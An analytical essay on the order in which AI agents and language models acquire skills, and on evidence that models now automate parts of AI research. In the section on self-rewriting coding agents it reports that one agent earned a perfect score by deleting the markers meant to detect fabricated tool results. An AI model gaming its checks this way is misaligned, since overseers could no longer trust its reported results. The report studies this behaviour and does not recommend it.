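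The network began to take material into account at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000 steps, and control of space came later. The network learned standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. During that period, the probability it gave to four common replies to a popular first move rose from 20 to 80 percent. The order makes sense, since a good opening is of little use to a player who doesn't yet know what the pieces are worth.

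Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, reviewed games between checkpoints before seeing these results. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material in exchanges of pieces. He also thought the 64,000-step version handled king safety better than the 32,000-step version, and that the 128,000-step version was better than the 64,000-step version at predicting which attacks would succeed.

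A second training run produced much the same order of concepts, but some details depended on chance. In one well-known opening, two of four runs settled on one reply and two on another, each with a probability above 85 percent. In pretraining, too, the broad order of skills is more stable than the details. The order covers only concepts that people had already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, so a list of human concepts misses part of what it learned.

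AlphaZero uses the same search program throughout training, running 800 simulations before each training move, but its network gets better at directing the search. At first, the network considers all 20 opening moves equally likely. By the end, its probabilities are about as concentrated as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely moves. If every position offered 20 plausible moves, 800 simulations could cover all the possibilities two moves ahead (20² = 400) but not three (20³ = 8,000). With seven plausible moves, they could cover three (7³ = 343). The real search doesn't divide its simulations evenly, but it does look further ahead as the network rules out bad moves. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaZero seems to learn short-term tactics before long-term strategy, though the difference they measured was slight.

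AlphaZero's search procedure is fixed, so it can't learn to search longer on a hard position or to replace the search with a better one. A language model's written reasoning is part of its output, so reinforcement learning can change how long it reasons and when it backtracks. AlphaZero's search can also make a skill appear before the network has learned it. In tests of whether AlphaZero could use particular concepts in the board game Hex, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found that it began to pass earlier in training with the search than with the network alone.

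AlphaZero began learning to judge who was winning before it could play a sensible opening, and this judgement is the closest thing it has to checking its own work. Language models seem to learn in the opposite order, answering questions before they can usefully check their answers. A likely reason is that AlphaZero's judgement gets feedback from the result of every game, while pretraining gives a language model no feedback on whether its own answers are right.

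### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated hiders and seekers at OpenAI. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders earned 1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there were no other rewards, and in particular none for using the objects. New strategies appeared in this order:

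| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before they build |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the spare boxes first |

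The researchers had expected progress to end with the locked ramps. Nobody had planned box riding as a strategy, but the simulation let agents push themselves along while holding a box beneath them.

The order of the stages comes largely from the competition. Seekers have little use for ramps until hiders build shelters, and hiders have no reason to lock up ramps until seekers use them. When the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the stages appeared.

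Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of world. On three, the trained agents learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents that started with random weights. On a fourth, building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the building skill was too entangled with the rest of the agents' behaviour to transfer easily.

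### Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player starts with nothing and has to gather materials and make tools. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained an agent called DreamerV3 to find diamonds without human examples. It learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions, and practises on those predictions. In each episode, it earned a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items. In the usual order, these are a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond.

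Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each. All ten found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end they found one in only 0.4 percent of episodes. The three other methods the researchers tried got as far as the iron pickaxe.

The rules of the game largely dictate this order, because a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone and cobblestone to make a stone pickaxe. The same is true of Crafter, a simpler game that researchers built to test agents on 22 achievements. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives the example that an agent must collect wood, place a table and stand near it before it can make a wooden pickaxe. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists 18 of the achievements as easy because an ordinary agent can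 learn them. The four hard ones include making iron tools and collecting diamonds. These orders show how far an agent got along a chain of prerequisites, but little about which skills it would find easy if it could learn them in any order.

At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) had already tried a different approach in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, which was to learn from about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos collected from the internet. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their actions, and trained a program to infer the actions from the pictures. They used this program to label the internet videos, then trained a model on the labeled videos to predict a player's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token.

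Without any reward, this model learned to chop down trees and make planks and crafting tables. It also swam, hunted animals and searched villages for rare items. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe, which comes after the diamond in the chain. They compared three starting points:

| Starting point | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
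| Random weights | Never reliably collected logs |
| Model trained on all the videos | Reached iron ore and furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| The same model, fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, diamonds in almost 20 percent, diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent |

The agent with random weights occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires no logs or planks, so it reached the third item on the usual list before mastering the first. Otherwise, pretraining mainly changed how far the agents got, since the game still determined most of the order in which they obtained items.

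DreamerV3 succeeded from random weights where OpenAI's agent failed, partly because its version of the game was easier. OpenAI's agents used a mouse and keyboard as people do, and had to choose the attack action 60 times in a row to get a log. If a random agent chooses it half the time, its chance of doing so is

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁸.

DreamerV3 could break blocks without holding down a key for as long, and make items with single commands instead of dragging them around a menu.

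Dreamer 4, a more recent agent in the same series, learns from recorded human play and so doesn't count as trained from scratch. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractors' games and never let it practise in Minecraft itself. Using a mouse and keyboard, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images, to imitate the same recordings. Gemma 3 made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes and did better than an agent that learned to imitate from random weights. But pretraining a model to predict Minecraft videos helped imitation more than Gemma 3's broader pretraining did, although Gemma 3 had used far more data and compute.

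### The argument from what agents encounter

The case that language models should learn self-improvement skills first has three premises:

1. An agent learns only the skills that its environment exposes it to or rewards.
2. The environments in which researchers have trained agents from scratch contain no code or research.
3. Human text contains both.

If all three are true, it seems to follow that language models will learn to code and do research earlier than these agents.

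The first premise is mostly right if it includes skills that the designers didn't have in mind. Nobody rewarded the hiders for building shelters or expected the seekers to ride boxes, but the environment allowed both and competition made them useful. Exposure can also matter more than reward. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to predict what it would observe. Shelter-building didn't transfer, which supports the premise because it suggests that practice in one setting may not give an agent much skill even in a similar one.

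The second premise is true of chess, hide-and-seek and Minecraft, but not in general. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), a trained agent did better than a human expert on all 22 of Crafter's achievements, but it still had no code to learn from. A few other agents, however, have learned from scratch to write short programs or design neural networks.

The third premise is clearly true of code but weaker for research judgement, much of which never reaches a published paper. The argument also assumes that a model can learn to do something by seeing records of people doing it. OpenAI's results with Minecraft videos suggest that it can, but imperfectly. After pretraining, the model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44.

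The main objection is that the conclusion reflects the choice of environment. An agent trained only on chess would likewise learn chess before an agent trained only on Go, because the second agent never plays chess. To test whether learning from text is a faster route to programming, we would have to train the from-scratch agent in an environment where it can write programs.

### Finding a first program by chance

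Defenders of the argument can reply that such an agent would hardly ever succeed by chance. If a program consists of 20 tokens and each can be any of 1,000, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random will match a given solution once in 10⁶⁰ tries on average. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 10⁵¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds). A language model that gives each correct token a probability of 80 percent would write the same program in about 1 percent of its attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

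The difference matters because common reinforcement-learning algorithms make no progress if a model almost never produces a rewarded answer, as Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*.

But the calculation exaggerates the difficulty. Most programming problems have many solutions, which may differ only in variable names or the order of some steps. If 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁶⁰ sequences worked, a random agent would find one about once in 10¹⁰ tries, which is slow but possible on modern computers. Designers can also give the agent a smaller language. With 20 instructions instead of 1,000 tokens, there would be only about 10²⁶ sequences of the same length.

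Rewards for partial success can help even more, if they come often enough. Suppose the agent had to match one particular solution but earned a reward for every two correct tokens in a row. It would need about a million tries for each pair and ten million for the whole program. If the reward came only after every five correct tokens, each group of five would take about 10¹⁵ tries. A real checker can reward a program for passing some of its tests, though it can't reward an agent for matching a solution that nobody has written yet. How much this helps depends on whether programs that pass a few tests are close to programs that pass them all.

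Agents also have better ways to explore than acting at random. Tuyls and colleagues note that algorithms that reward an agent for trying something new have learned complex behaviour from scratch in games and robotics, but that it is unclear which of these methods would work at the scale of modern language models, where the number of possible outputs is enormous.

How hard exploration is therefore depends partly on the environment. In Minecraft, easier controls turned an almost impossible first step into one that DreamerV3 could learn. Designers could do the same for programming with a small language, very short first exercises and frequent partial rewards. But before an agent could write software in general, they would have to do this for a great many kinds of program. They would also need people or other programs to produce the exercises, whereas human text already includes worked examples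 of nearly every common programming task. The reply therefore works quite well for general programming, but not for a single narrow task.

### Agents that wrote programs or improved learning

Several systems have used reinforcement learning, without human text, to do things that resemble AI research. In each of them, people built part of the process and training supplied the rest:

| System | What training produced | What people built |
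|---|---|---|
| Neural architecture search | A controller that proposes network designs | The menu of design choices, and the loop that tests each design |
| AlphaTensor and AlphaDev | A network that suggests and evaluates the next step | The search program, the rules and the scoring |
| DiscoRL | A rule for training agents | The procedure that improves the rule |
| AdA | An ability to learn new tasks quickly | The tasks and the training algorithm |

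In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a controller network describes another network as a series of tokens, such as the number and size of its filters. A program builds the network, trains it and measures its accuracy on new examples, and this accuracy is the controller's reward. Exploration is much easier than in ordinary programming, because the controller chooses from a limited set of options and even a mediocre network gets a useful score. The search still takes a lot of computation. The original work used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The controller learned something about design, but it had no control over what the networks were for or how they were tested.

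Google DeepMind's AlphaDev is a more direct counterexample to the second premise, because it writes code. It uses AlphaZero's approach to build short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time, earning rewards for correctness and speed. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, note that computers use basic algorithms like these trillions of times a day. Google DeepMind's announcement (2023) says that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed ones that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. AlphaTensor, a related system from 2022, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in neural networks.

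These results show that an agent can discover valuable code without having read any. But like AlphaZero, AlphaDev and AlphaTensor only learn where to search, using a search procedure that people wrote on a problem that people set. An agent that has learned to find fast code for sorting a few numbers can't use that skill to write a web page or prepare training data. Its discoveries may improve other software, but its skill is much narrower than a language model's ability to program.

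DiscoRL comes closer to AI research because it learns a method of training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the update rule that determines how an agent's weights should change after it acts. An earlier project, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced this with a learned rule for both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. According to its DiscoRL page, Google DeepMind trained a newer rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. The rule matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks.

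A better update rule makes later agents more capable, and the gain lasts. In DiscoRL, a separate procedure written by people adjusted the rule while the agents played, so that agents would learn more from their experience. DiscoRL therefore produced a tool for self-improvement, but the agents did not learn to invent such tools.

The clearest learned skill is the ability of AdA (Adaptive Agent) to adapt quickly to new tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained AdA in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. It used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks and earns more reward if it learns each new one quickly. After training, AdA adapted to unseen tasks about as fast as trained human players did.

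AdA adapts without changing its weights. It tries something, observes the result and adjusts its next attempt, so part of the learning process is now a skill of the agent. This is the counterpart of a language model's ability to learn from context, and whether it counts as self-improvement is just as debatable. But it shows that a system can learn how to learn without human text.

### How the two readings fare

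Language models probably need less training compute to learn general programming than agents trained from scratch, because an agent that starts from random weights would first have to discover much of what text supplies. But nobody appears to have run a fair test, and the failure of game-playing agents to code doesn't settle the question. DreamerV3 trained for about nine days on a single A100 processor, which can do roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so each run used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The language models Gopher and Chinchilla each used some 2,000 times as much. Even if DreamerV3 had spent its nine days on programming exercises and failed to learn to code, that would have told us little about what an agent could learn with as much compute as a language model.

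Minecraft offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between pretrained agents and agents trained from scratch. With the same controls and rewards, OpenAI's agent learned far more when it was pretrained on videos than when it started from random weights. But OpenAI used 720 GPUs for about nine days to pretrain its largest model, and the agent with random weights got no extra training to compensate. DreamerV3, trained from scratch on one GPU, found its first diamonds in about the same time, though it had easier controls and found diamonds much less reliably. The results support pretraining as a solution to the exploration problem, but they don't show that it saves compute overall.

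The reading could well be false for narrow skills. AlphaDev found fast sorting programs without pretraining on human text, while the total training for a language model that did the same would include its pretraining. That total looks much smaller if we divide it among the thousands of other things the language model can do, so a fair comparison would have to state in advance whether both systems must learn one skill or many. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a step toward such a comparison for learned training rules, comparing methods by the experience and training time they need as well as by their performance.

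The rank reading, that self-improvement skills come earlier in a language model's own order of learning, has less support. The recorded orders for hide-and-seek and Minecraft include no self-improvement skills, so they can't be compared. In chess, the best available match is evidence against this reading, because AlphaZero started to judge positions before it learned openings, while language models tend to answer before they can check. But this is only one pair of skills, and a reader could reasonably reject it if they think judging a chess position is too different from checking an answer. DiscoRL is even harder to place, because its only learned product is a way of improving agents and there is no other skill to rank it against.

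Learning from context may be the best skill for a future comparison, because both language models and agents like AdA can acquire it. Its simplest form appears within the first 1 percent of a language model's pretraining. Researchers could save checkpoints of an agent like AdA and test when it first improves between attempts at an unfamiliar task, and whether that comes before or after it learns to move around, use objects and remember where things are. They would need to choose comparable skills for the language model in advance. If the agent learned to adapt only after most of its other skills, that would be the first real evidence for the rank reading.

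## Which parts of AI research language models learned to do first

DiscoRL produced better training rules and AlphaDev produced faster sorting programs, but both worked inside loops that people had written and the agents couldn't change. A language model that can program can also edit the loop. Researchers first tried this on scaffolds, which a model can rewrite in minutes, and AI companies now use language models in most stages of building new models. Most of the evidence compares successive models by date, not checkpoints within a single training run.

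### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is a piece of code too, so the researchers ran it on itself:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ).

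Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and û is its score, the average quality of the programs it produces on ordinary tasks.

In the main test, the improver had to write programs that recover a hidden rule from noisy data. Average results on new examples rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which were probably in its pretraining data. GPT-3.5 could already write short programs, so the ability to code seems to have come before the ability to make useful changes to an improver. This early evidence comes from three models, though, and mostly from one task.

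The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) edits a complete coding agent. The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and its job was to fix bugs in real software. The system then repeated the following loop 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a change to the parent's code.
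3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on a set of bugs.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

Only the scaffold changes. The language model's weights, the tests, the archive and the rule for picking parents stay fixed. But an agent uses its scaffold to edit code, so a better scaffold may also help it make better changes to the next one.

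The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent fixed 20 percent of the bugs, and its best later agent fixed 50 percent. The useful changes were ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and comparing them. When Alessio asked GPT-5 to build tools for itself, it built them but then did not use them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less likely to have this problem because it tests each change on real tasks, where useless additions give an agent no advantage.

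To see whether the agents had become better at improving agents, the researchers repeated the run but had the first agent make all the changes. The best score was about 39 percent. By this comparison, 19 of the 30 points came from accumulating changes and 11 from the agents' growing skill at making them. Yudkowsky's stricter idea of recursive self-improvement requires this growing skill. However, a run took about two weeks, so the researchers couldn't repeat it often, and some of the 11 points may be due to luck. When they removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, the best score was about 23 percent.

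The loop can also improve the score without improving the agent. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from making up results for tools they hadn't run. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

Fixing bugs and producing good successors are somewhat different skills. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do. For example, an agent that fixes 40 percent of the bugs might have descendants that average 45 percent, while one that fixes 44 percent might have descendants that don't improve on it. The paper's system therefore chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform, and it found better agents with less computing.

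Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Hyperagents*. They combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, and the system can edit all of it. This matters outside coding, because an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't get better at editing code as a result. Their agents improved at coding, reviewing papers, grading mathematical proofs and designing rewards for robots. The agents also built themselves tools for improving, such as a memory of earlier attempts, and these tools helped when the researchers transferred them to a new kind of task. People still supplied the tasks and the scores.

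### Engineering inside AI companies

All of these loops rely on a model's engineering skill, which AI companies have measured in their own daily work. Anthropic tracks how often Claude finishes a coding session without an employee correcting it. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In one such case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

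The 76 percent figure has weaknesses. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and employees may change what they ask for as they learn what Claude can do. An engineer who corrects nothing may also have missed a mistake. Still, these problems alone can't easily explain a 50-point rise, unless the judging or the mix of tasks changed a great deal in half a year.

OpenAI's results are lower and more uneven than Anthropic's. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and OpenAI says they completed 23 percent in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at complex code that serves finished models (25 percent). The overall figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 76 percent because the companies count different tasks and define success differently.

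Some of the successes also need help from people. In the company's earlier figures, from the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that needs this help can still be useful, but its success doesn't show that it can do the work alone.

In January 2026, most of the output of OpenAI's agents was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during the year, and one team stopped holding them. Troubleshooting suits language models well because error messages are text and it is clear whether a fix has worked.

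### Experiments with a goal that people set

Researchers usually have to reproduce a published result before they can build on it. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can do this by rerunning a paper's code on its data and obtaining the same results. Anthropic reports that AI systems scored about 20 percent in 2024 and nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. The model doesn't have to decide what to test or how, because both are already specified in the paper.

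The company's test of speeding up a small training program leaves more decisions to Claude. People set the goal and the correctness checks, but Claude has to find its own ways to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person can make it 4 times as fast with up to a day's work.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the number 52, which depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and says it isn't a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is better evidence because they all started with the same program. The comparison with people is less complete, since a researcher given a month instead of a day might also achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up.

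In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of agents run a longer project in which they proposed their own hypotheses. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The floor was the performance of the weak supervisor alone, and the ceiling was that of the strong model after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the distance between them that a method recovered:

share = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

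Two human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80, those shares would mean accuracies of 64.6 and 79.4 percent.

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. Two people working full time for a week would work about 80 hours, roughly a tenth as long. Agents can work in parallel, so their hours are much easier to obtain, but the result doesn't show that an hour of their work was better than an hour of a researcher's. The winning methods also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. This may be partly because agents that try many ideas against one score tend to find some that suit that particular test.

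The agents designed every experiment, so they did more than carry out instructions. However, people had chosen a problem with a numerical score. An agent could try an idea and drop it if the score didn't go up. Most decisions about what to research have no such score.

### Choosing the next step

To measure research judgement more directly, Anthropic reviewed real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments where the researcher led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better in 51 percent of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

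Anthropic chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose badly at one moment in five, independently of each other. The model would choose well at 80 percent of the researcher's bad moments and appear far superior, although at the researcher's good moments it would never do better and would sometimes do worse. In this simple picture, a win rate of 64 percent would mean that the model chooses badly at 36 percent of moments, compared with 20 percent for the researcher.

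Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the best model's rate was also 20 percent, we can ask what would happen over a mixture of both kinds of moment. With a share w of bad moments, the model would win in

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of them. It would win more than half only if w were above about 0.68, so the researchers would have to be going astray more than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic used the second set to check whether the judge simply favours Claude, and the low figure suggests that it doesn't. The company states openly that the main test isn't a fair contest between people and models.

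The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. But the difference is only 17 wins out of 129, so chance could account for part of it. The test also covers only modest judgements, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. That is easier to learn from a transcript than deciding which problems a team should work on for the next year.

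OpenAI's finding that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of its agents' output is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and a one-sentence decision to cancel a project may save a month of work. Researchers may also keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or are responsible for the result, so what they delegate is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

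Some evidence suggests that models can learn to judge research ideas with enough training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), an early experiment cited by Chan and colleagues, tested whether models could predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. On a set of ideas about language processing, a system built around a model fine-tuned on the outcomes of earlier papers was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for human experts. Models without this training did no better than guessing. The experiment suggests that models lacked this judgement partly because nobody had trained them on it, though choosing between two existing ideas is a much narrower skill than finding a good one.

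### From faster work to faster progress

If models can do so much of the work, AI research should be moving faster, but the speedup is hard to measure. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for problems including its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

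Counting code avoids the problem of people's impressions but raises others. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in merged code implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. We can see how this kind of reasoning works from a simple formula, in which

output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a).

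If a is one-third and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the code adds nothing, the useful increase is fourfold and output rises by only about 59 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on the value of the code, which nobody has measured well. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic believed by August that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they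 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR then tried to measure progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people, and studied data on models, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main calculation used Anthropic's index of capability, which combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

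The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That is much harder to argue when the unreleased models are included. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

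METR tentatively judges that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is less than half. His argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a model in which

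progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. Suppose that a company doubles both. Its progress doubles, but if it had doubled the labour alone, progress would have risen only about 46 percent (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Tadepalli's reason for expecting both to grow is that more productive researchers can make use of more machines, so the company has a strong incentive to supply them. This also gives METR a possible reply. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause of the progress that the compute brought.

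Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain.

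Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, judged from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones.

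Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Yet in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

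Both statements could be true if AI helped keep progress on its old trend, or if the effect grew after the October report. Google's experience shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without obviously changing its rate of progress, while Anthropic's shows that a large speed-up may be possible even when people still choose the research directions. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate consist mostly of well-specified tasks, though, so they can show whether models are improving faster at such tasks but not whether the same is true of judgement.

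### Difficulty, task length or ease of checking

Models learned to do engineering and well-specified experiments before they showed much research judgement. It is less clear which of those two came first. Claude was already speeding up training code in May 2025, soon after coding agents began to run code for themselves, and it surpassed skilled people at this while OpenAI's agents still usually failed at complex code for serving models. We might therefore group engineering and well-specified experiments together as early skills, though models learned some of these tasks later than others.

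How difficult tasks are for people does not fully explain which parts of AI research models learned first. It fits the way companies give specified tasks to new employees and leave the choice of problems to senior ones. But models achieved a 52-fold speed-up, which would be hard for an experienced engineer, and Newsroom America reports that they fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though grading a philosophy essay is routine work for a teaching assistant. Defining difficulty by what models find hard would make the explanation circular.

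Task length matters within one kind of work. Agents need more help with engineering tasks of four to eight hours than with shorter ones, and METR's time horizons are based on the same pattern. But task length doesn't explain why judgement lags behind engineering. Proposing a next step takes only a paragraph, yet models usually failed to improve on the researcher's choice when it was a good one. Anthropic's agents, on the other hand, succeeded at a project that took 800 hours in total. Models have read far more research than any person, so the years of experience people need to develop good judgement don't show that proposing a next step is a long task for a model.

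Ease of checking fits best. A stopwatch and correctness tests can score a faster training program, and the supervision project had a scoring formula. But it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and even then nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced. The same contrast appears within coding, where a program can test whether code runs but a person has to judge whether it is clear. Anthropic says there is clear evidence that Claude's code works. Many of its employees thought that in late 2025 this code was still harder than human code for another engineer to understand and build on, and that by the spring of 2026 it had only recently become about as good.

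Code for serving models is a problem for this explanation. Checking whether such code gives the right output and how fast it runs is fairly easy, yet OpenAI's agents failed at three-quarters of these tasks. The faults may appear only on large clusters under heavy use, where an agent can't run hundreds of trials. Or the public text that models learn from may contain little code of this kind, since companies keep it secret. Either would mean that a task can be checkable in principle but still offer few chances to learn.

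Part of the order also comes from how people define the categories. When a researcher chooses the question and the measure of success, she has already done the part that requires judgement, and the rest is by definition a specified experiment. If the model had to make those choices, the same project would test judgement. We should therefore expect judgement to seem like the last skill models learn in any account that divides research this way.

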